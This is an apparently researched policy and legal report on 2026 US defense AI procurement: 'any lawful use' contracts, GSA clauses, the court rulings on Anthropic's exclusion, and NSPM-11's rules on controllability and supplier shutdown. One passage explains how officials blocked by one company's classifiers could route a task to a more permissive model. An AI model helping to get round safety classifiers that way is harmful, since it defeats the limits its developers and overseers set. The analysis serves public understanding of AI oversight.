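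On April 27, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and news of its deal with the Pentagon broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. *Google’s Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* reports that the letter eventually passed 600 signatures, including those of more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The letter had no visible effect on the contract. Google had left the drone challenge two months earlier.

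The 2018 protest against Project Maven had been far more successful, ending a contract. One likely reason is that Google had since dropped the promises it made in 2018, so employees could no longer hold it to them. Rivals were also ready to supply the same service. Public criticism achieved more at OpenAI, which changed its contract within days.

### The companies cleared in May

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) and AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* listed SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. The South China Morning Post also listed Oracle, for a total of eight companies.

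Curry (2026) reports in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the Pentagon would get models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and computing infrastructure from Amazon and Microsoft. A lawful-use term matters most for the model suppliers, because their models may refuse requests. A cloud host can set conditions on what runs on its servers, but it does not control how another company's model responds.

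In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and what the terms were on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether OpenAI's wording of February 28 still applied on May 1. Nearly every public argument about OpenAI's safeguards relies on text from February and March, and the company may since have agreed to different terms. Warren also noted that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model and asked how the Pentagon had chosen it.

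### How each kind of limit responds to a change in the rules

If the Pentagon wanted a model to guide drones that choose their own targets, and Hegseth removed the requirement for human judgment from Directive 3000.09, the effect on a developer's limits would depend on how the contract worded them.

| Kind of limit | Example | Effect of the new directive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | None, unless the company agrees to new terms | The company may never learn of a violation |
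| Promise to follow the rules in force | OpenAI's clause on "human control", read literally | The limit loosens along with the directive | The Pentagon writes the rule that binds it |
| Promise to follow the rules as of a fixed date | OpenAI's own interpretation of its contract | None, because the 2023 text still applies | The Pentagon may interpret the contract differently |
| Safeguard under the company's control | OpenAI's classifiers | None, unless the company changes them | Classifiers miss what they fail to recognize |
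| Safeguard the government can have changed | Google's safety settings, as reported | The government can ask Google to adjust them | The company cannot hold out |

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes to those rules cannot loosen the contract. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date, but the sentence about human control has no date and refers to whatever law or policy requires. The unpublished parts of the contract may clarify whether later changes could loosen it.

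The surveillance terms would be more durable, even without a fixed date. Only Congress can amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and neither Congress nor the president can change the Fourth Amendment alone, although a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333 alone and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The March ban on deliberate tracking also comes closer to prohibiting a use outright, since it covers purchased data that the government may otherwise be free to analyze.

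If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI could terminate it. That is a drastic remedy, and OpenAI would first have to detect the breach.

### "Any lawful use" as standard language

After Hegseth's January memo, a legal commentary on LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not yet released the "any lawful use" wording it planned for AI contracts. The memo's 180-day deadline passed on July 8, and by December 2026 there was still no clear public sign of such a clause in the defense acquisition rules, though officials may have circulated one internally.

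The Pentagon could negotiate directly with each leading developer, so it did not need a general clause to get what it wanted from them. Google accepted the new language as an amendment. A standard clause would matter more for ordinary contracts, such as those with the many companies that build military software on another company's model. Without one, contracting officers may be using different versions of "lawful use" across contracts.

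The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, went further in public. On March 6, a week after the break with Anthropic, it released a draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors to retrain their models. A company would therefore have had to turn off filters that enforced its usage policy, but not remove refusals the model had learned in training.

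GSA narrowed the license after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June revision limited it to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. An agency that bought a model to summarize public comments could no longer cite the license to justify using the model for surveillance.

The final clause took effect on October 19. It overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also suspend use of a model at any time, and that vendors must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails. The reporting requirement is a useful protection for buyers. It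 also shows that "any lawful use" and safety are separate questions, since an agency can reject a vendor's limits on how a model is used and still want to know when the model becomes less reliable.

### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The administration has also set rules for the answers given by large language models that agencies buy. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order's one example of an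 ideological dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. The Pentagon followed on October 20, 2026, with a memo from John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon tailor the language to the risk of the purchase. He attached three templates:

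- a memorandum in which the office that needs the AI selects how much transparency to require;
- language telling bidders which documents they must submit;
- contract terms for the final agreement.

Truth-seeking is a sensible requirement for military work. If an analyst asks whether a truck in a blurred photograph carries a missile, the model should answer that the photograph is not clear enough to tell. Neutrality is harder to enforce, because documentation of how a vendor trained a model does not prove that its answers are free of ideology. The guidance acknowledges that resellers may know little about the training. It is unclear whether the CDAO set the "model objectivity" benchmarks that were due in April.

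The neutrality rule covers the content of a model's answers and "any lawful use" covers the purposes for which staff may use the model, but the two could overlap when a model refuses a request. If Claude or ChatGPT declined on ethical grounds to help plan a strike, an official might call the refusal an ideological judgment and use the neutrality rule as a second basis for challenging the developer's safety training. Trump's order does not require officials to interpret the rule that way, and the reported parts of Tenaglia's guidance do not mention refusals.

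Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about GSA's draft AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. The Pentagon's new templates still used "unbiased AI principles" three weeks after GSA issued that version. A developer selling the same model to GSA and the Pentagon may have to meet two standards.

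### Whether the terms protect enough

OpenAI argues that several layers of protection are better than one. It claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, because it can enforce its limits as well as write them down. It also says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of one company.

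Warren replies that a lawful-use standard offers little protection where the law imposes few limits, as with purchased data and lethal autonomous weapons. Her objection applies strongly to Google's reported terms, which let the government decide what is lawful and request changes to the safeguards. It applies less to OpenAI's ban on deliberate tracking, which explicitly covers purchased data.

OpenAI's safeguards also cover only OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon can avoid each company's limits more easily because it has several suppliers. If OpenAI's classifiers block a task, an office with access to Gemini or Grok can try it there, so the most permissive contract sets the effective limit.

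Outsiders would need to see the other seven companies' contracts to check how much protection they offer. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text by July 20, in unclassified form as far as practicable. It is unclear whether he replied.

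## What the courts decided about the Anthropic exclusion

Two federal courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate order that keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

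### Why there were two cases

Hegseth based his March 3 determination on two laws, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Congress passed the first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military computer systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

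| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
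| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which can wait if the need is urgent |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it to perform work for the agency |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

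Anthropic therefore had to file in Washington to challenge the exclusion under the 2018 law. It challenged everything else in California, including Trump's order and Hegseth's post, and filed both cases on March 9. The 2010 law limits court review in some circumstances, but Lawfare argued early on that the limit might protect only decisions to withhold information and could not protect actions the law never authorized.

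### The March injunction

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all the measures before her while the case continued. "If the concern is the integrity of the operational chain of command," she wrote, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Under Secretary Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

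The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency pause. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The injunction did not affect the exclusion under the 2018 law.

### Lin's final ruling

Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California is based on free speech, due process and the limits of the 2010 law.

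For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech had substantially motivated that response. Lin found most of the evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Officials first raised the idea that Anthropic was a supply chain risk after the talks had become public.

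The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of the contract, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. This inference is less convincing, because on February 24 Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted those terms.

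Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because barring a company from all federal work and telling other companies to shun it goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that rule. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

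On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand. An emergency could have justified waiting until afterward, but she found none. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Notice would have had practical value, because Anthropic could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable Claude during an operation.

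Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress aimed that law at covert acts such as planting malicious code, she wrote, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken the procedures meant to prevent misuse of the law:

- Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.
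- Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent six committees identical notices, and none discussed any.
- Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly announced the result.

The government's explanation also changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk of hidden changes in new versions.

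Lin ruled that a permanent injunction was appropriate and refused the government's request to pause it for a week. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including NASA, had taken only interim steps that the company could not challenge under one of the laws it invoked. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

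### The appeals court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

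At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, focused on how unpredictable AI is. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson suggested that Hegseth had overreached. The three judges split the same way in September.

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, began with the text of the 2018 law. He read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On his reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse some requests manipulates the model to deny its use. The developer's reasons are irrelevant because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

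Katsas's opinion gives examples of such training. Anthropic prevents Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Katsas added that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

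There is little evidence for those last two points. According to Lin, the only refusals the government cited were by the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

Katsas's point about future versions is stronger. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, but it decides how to train each new one, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old model forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's remark that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

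Hegseth also had to find that no milder measure was reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That explains why a partial ban was unattractive, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon could not ban Claude in its contracts without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

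On procedure, Anthropic argued that Hegseth had falsely claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded to them, and Hegseth declined to reconsider on June 3, so an earlier hearing would probably have changed nothing. The majority also held that the Constitution allowed the lack of advance notice because of the need to act quickly. This weakens the right to advance notice, because officials rarely reverse decisions they have already announced.

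### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what "manipulate" means. In the 2018 law the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should cover the same sort of conduct. She also cited the law's history, and concluded that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who act subversively and by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

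She also warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable already counts as a risk. Under that reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation.

Each side has some support in the text. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, so the newer law is plainly broader. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others do not all require malice. But the phrase "otherwise manipulate" implies that the acts listed before it are examples of manipulation, and most of them are hostile. Henderson's reading also fits the subject of the law better, because if ordinary product design counts as manipulation, a supplier that blocks unsafe settings on a router could be a supply chain risk.

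### The disagreement over speech

The two rulings mostly do not conflict on the statutes, because the statutes' definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law, according to Bot Mutiny. But the rulings do conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

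The rulings differ partly because the judges considered different speech. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI, and found no link. Lin looked at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands, which Michael expressly held against the company in his memo. She also examined Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

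Katsas better explains how the exclusion began, because Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei published his refusal. Lin's explanation accounts better for the exclusion's breadth and tone, since a dispute over two clauses did not require Trump to bar civilian agencies from using Claude, or Hegseth to bar contractors from any dealings with Anthropic.

### What the rulings permit

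The combined effect is easiest to see with an aircraft manufacturer that works for both the Pentagon and airlines.

| Situation | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops using Claude itself | Allowed through ordinary purchasing decisions | Allowed under the 2018 law | Lawful |
| The manufacturer builds Claude into maintenance software for Air Force jets | The Pentagon cannot use the 2010 designation to stop it | The Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law | Barred |
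| The manufacturer uses Claude to answer airlines' questions about civilian planes | Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was illegal | The exclusion upheld concerns Pentagon systems and work for the Pentagon | Allowed |

There is a gray area between the last two situations. The exclusion probably applies if an engineer uses Claude to write code that ends up in a fighter jet. It is less clear whether it applies when an accountant uses Claude to check an invoice for the jet contract, because Claude contributes nothing to the product. A cautious company may ban Claude from its whole defense division to avoid deciding which uses are allowed.

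Civilian agencies are allowed to buy Claude, because Hegseth made his determination only for the Pentagon and Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried out Trump's order.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling probably matters more for other suppliers than Lin's does. Other agency heads can also use the 2018 law, and every challenge under it goes to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's definition applies nationwide unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. A Secretary who wants to exclude another company can rely on the 2018 law and avoid Lin's reading of the 2010 law.

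On Katsas's reading of the definition, OpenAI's safety software is manipulation that denies a function, because it lets the company block requests on classified networks, even though the Pentagon agreed to it. To exclude OpenAI, the Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority reviewed those findings in Anthropic's case with considerable deference. Before 2026, a supplier that insisted on its own limits mainly risked losing the contract, but it now also risks exclusion from other companies' military contracts.

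### Reactions

Contractors had complained of confusion well before the final rulings. Several trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They wrote that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work Claude had helped produce, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. After the September decision, CCIA argued that the majority had turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

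Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier embedded in military systems. His argument supports replacing such a supplier, which Lin allowed, more than it supports Hegseth's attempt to cut off the supplier's unrelated business.

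Anthropic had far more outside support, with briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, civil liberties groups, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analyzed Hegseth's Defense Production Act threat, also filed one. Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, noted that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

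### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's definition gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
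- Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with one conclusory sentence about urgency, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- An American company received less procedural protection than the same court has required for groups accused of foreign terrorism.
- The majority overlooked the Pentagon's own statements when it found no retaliation for speech.

The third argument may be the easiest for other judges to accept, because it doesn't require them to decide what "manipulate" means or question Hegseth's motives. It also fits the court's August decision on Hesai. But a win on that ground alone might only require the Pentagon to repeat the process. In the Hesai case, the court sent the label back for reconsideration without cancelling it.

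Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the judges would probably grant this one. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts over speech gives the full court another reason to rehear the case.

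No decision on the request had been made public by early December, so the exclusion remained in force. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. In California, the September ruling removed the reason for pausing the government's appeal of the March injunction, but it is unclear whether that appeal has resumed or whether the government has appealed Lin's final decision.

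## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI

On June 5, 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were pending, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. Trump kept most of Biden's measures for adopting AI faster, dropped most of Biden's specific limits on its use, and added penalties for uncooperative suppliers. He left much of the detail to policies that officials had 90 or 120 days to write.

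### The four pillars

The White House text groups the policy under four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers", and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** Agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customize it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
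- **Assurance.** AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and go through rigorous testing, and no supplier may be able to switch it off.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

NSPM-11 defines all four qualities listed under assurance. Suppose a model flags military trucks in drone footage. It is reliable if it flags them without failure in the conditions its makers specified, such as clear daylight. It is robust if it keeps working in other conditions, such as a dust storm. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior" of the model toward a given objective, such as not flagging ambulances. Controllability means that people can monitor the model and correct it, for instance by withdrawing it if it mistakes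 buses for military trucks.

Testers can measure the first two qualities fairly directly. Steerability is harder to verify because it concerns a model's inner workings, which remain poorly understood. The definition does not specify whose objectives the model should pursue.

The Pentagon's 2020 principles called for AI that was "reliable" and "governable", and NSPM-11 retains both ideas. Two other 2020 principles, "traceable" and "equitable", have no counterpart among the memorandum's four qualities. Controllability is slightly weaker than "governable" because it requires corrective action but not specifically a way to switch the system off. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", meaning how agencies detect and recover from AI failures, but the public text does not use the term again and no office is responsible for it.

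### Suppliers' power over deployed systems

The most distinctive part of NSPM-11 limits companies' control over AI that the government already uses. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block the use of a system that personnel depend on, or disable or degrade it. They must also ensure that no one can materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the memorandum, the exception for approval seems to apply only to changes, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* also applies it to disabling and degrading. The *Fact Sheet*'s reading is more practical because the government may sometimes want a supplier to shut down a faulty system.

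The rule covers what a company can do, regardless of what it intends. By that test, Anthropic arguably did better than OpenAI. Anthropic said under oath that it could not alter or shut down deployed models, whereas OpenAI supplies a cloud service with filters it controls. A contract could forbid OpenAI to cut off that service, but OpenAI would still be technically able to do so. Officials will probably accept such a promise, because otherwise they would have to give up most commercial cloud AI.

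Requiring approval for material changes to a model improves safety by giving testers a chance to repeat their checks. Otherwise, a supplier could update a model without notice, and a unit might go on trusting test results that no longer apply. But the memorandum does not define "materially", and an agency that reads the word broadly could delay an urgent security fix.

NSPM-11 does not mention usage policies or "any lawful use" terms. In his assessment of the memorandum, Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), says the Anthropic dispute raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what the government may lawfully do with it. He thinks the rule settles the first question in the government's favor but leaves open who decides what is lawful.

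### Ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct"

Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The instruction covers subcontracts, so a developer that reaches the Pentagon through another company's software could lose that business too. An agency can terminate a contract for default, if the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists terminations among the tasks due within 90 days, but the clause has no deadline.

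Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the targets as companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The timing makes that the likely purpose, but the memorandum's wording is much broader. A company that repeatedly delivered unreliable models would also be acting against the pillars. Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern, whether a company's dealings with private customers count, or whether the company gets a hearing first.

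The clause does not fit Anthropic's case neatly, because the company's two restrictions were purely contractual. An official relying on the clause would have to argue that a written restriction enables a company to "prevent use" of a system.

Agency heads may set up a waiver process and keep using a company for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to run tests or share intelligence about threats. They must personally report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Biden's framework also allowed one-year waivers, but those let an agency skip a safety practice rather than keep a supplier. It is unclear whether any agency has terminated a contract or granted a waiver under the clause.

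### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

The table compares NSPM-11 with the White House text of NSM-25 and the White House framework that accompanied it.

| Subject | Under NSM-25 and its framework | Under NSPM-11 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | A working group recommends faster purchasing and easier entry for new companies | Agencies revise purchasing to bring in the newest models from several suppliers | Kept, with more stress on speed |
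| Computing | Agencies plan facilities that can run large AI models | Officials write a roadmap for secure facilities and an AI test range | Kept |
| Espionage | Agencies help protect developers' secrets | Agencies form security partnerships with willing companies | Kept |
| Staff | Agencies hire and train AI specialists and help attract foreign experts | Agencies hire and train specialists and start a reserve of outside experts | Kept, except for foreign experts |
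| Human responsibility | Military use stays within a responsible human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable | Kept |
| Testing | High-impact uses need realistic tests and, where practicable, an independent reviewer | All AI needs "rigorous" testing, by methods still to come | Reworded: wider but vaguer |
| Research | Agencies prioritize AI safety, security and trustworthiness | Agencies prioritize reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Reworded |
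| Rights | Agencies protect human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety | Agencies respect civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law | Reworded and narrowed |
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific bans | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact uses | Agencies assess risks and bias, train operators and monitor results | No list of uses or practices | Dropped, unless the new governance policy restores them |
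| Inventories and waivers | Agencies list high-impact uses each year and publish a count of waivers | The new governance policy must include some form of reporting | Dropped, with a replacement due |
| Internal oversight | Agencies have chief AI officers, governance boards and protection for whistleblowers | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Other countries | Diplomats promote shared rules, and the Pentagon studies building AI with allies | Diplomats share findings about foreign AI threats with allies | Mostly dropped |
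| Progress reports | Agencies report to the president every year for at least five years | Agencies review their own guidance every year | Dropped |

Other law still imposes some of the dropped duties. Privacy and civil liberties officers, for example, have oversight duties under a statute that Trump cannot rescind. Biden had told agencies to follow international law when they used AI. NSPM-11 does not mention international law, but the law of war still applies.

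The White House said it was replacing NSM-25 because of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The first reason presumably refers to Biden's provisions on bias and equity. The framework did tell chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion, although its rules on bias mostly concerned unlawful discrimination and differences in accuracy between groups. There is little support in the text for the second reason, since Biden had asked for a competitive market and access to a wide range of AI systems. The Pentagon did come to depend on Claude for classified work while NSM-25 was in force, though not on Biden's instructions.

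### The prohibited uses

Although Trump did not name the framework in NSPM-11, he rescinded it along with NSM-25, which ended its nine prohibitions.

Some of the framework's prohibitions had repeated existing law. It barred agencies from using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or religion, and those acts are still illegal. Trump's ban on unlawful surveillance also adds little to the law, although the word "unauthorized" might cover surveillance that no official has approved. The ban would not stop an agency from using commercially bought data to profile Americans if government lawyers considered that legal and an official approved it.

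NSPM-11 also leaves out earlier prohibitions that went beyond existing law, including those against inferring a person's religion from biometric data alone and letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Analysts are no longer under a presidential order to warn readers when a report rests solely on AI output.

For the military, the biggest practical loss may be the rule on casualty estimates. Before a strike, staff estimate how many civilians it might kill, and commanders use the figure to decide whether the attack is lawful and worth carrying out. The framework let AI make such an estimate only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained people. The law of war still requires care to spare civilians, but it does not prescribe how to test the software. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it may not apply to a separate program that only estimates casualties.

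Biden's rule on nuclear weapons is also gone. It barred agencies from removing a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the ban beyond the launch itself to the warnings a president receives. AI could process satellite and radar data quickly and give leaders more time to decide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Biden's rule allowed such help as long as people stayed involved in the critical steps, where they might catch a false alarm.

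NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether any statute requires the same human role. The classified annex could contain such a rule, but the public could not check it, and a later president could rescind it.

### Tasks due by September and October 2026

Officials had until September 3, 90 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, to finish four tasks:

- an update of Directive 3000.09;
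- a governance policy for AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex;
- a roadmap for computing, including the AI test range.

Seven more were due by October 3:

- a review of purchasing rules;
- security partnerships with AI companies;
- exchanges through which agencies share data and models;
- the first steps toward a reserve of outside AI experts;
- an AI curriculum for national security staff;
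- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices;
- standard methods for testing AI.

By early December there was no public sign that officials had issued the directive, the governance policy or the annex. The government may have issued the annex without an announcement. The lack of any public sign is stronger evidence that the other two had not been issued, because the Pentagon publishes the current directive and Biden's equivalent of the governance policy was public.

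The governance policy matters most for AI outside weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for national security systems across agencies, had to write it with the White House budget office. The policy was supposed to follow M-25-21, the 2025 memo on civilian AI, as closely as appropriate. M-25-21 requires testing and risk assessments for uses it classifies as high-impact, so a close copy would restore a good part of what Trump rescinded.

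The committee was being reorganized that summer. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Trump had re-established it through another memorandum, NSPM-12. The committee had until July 12 to revise its operating procedures (National Law Review, 2026), more than a third of the way through the 90 days. The reorganization may have slowed the AI policy, though nobody has publicly explained the apparent delay.

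A model that the Pentagon buys to sort intercepted messages, for example, is exempt from the civilian rules. Biden's rules no longer exist, and no public replacement has appeared. The Pentagon's internal rules still apply, including the September 2026 software instruction, but the Pentagon can change or waive them without asking the White House.

It is unclear how many of the October tasks officials completed. The test methods could exist without being public, because they had to go to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review and were to be published only "where appropriate". The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil fits the aim of using several suppliers, but the Pentagon had planned it before June. Crowell & Moring point out that Trump did not explain how the expert reserve would work, and ask whether companies will come to see lending their staff to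 it as a condition of doing business with the military.

### The June 2 order on frontier models

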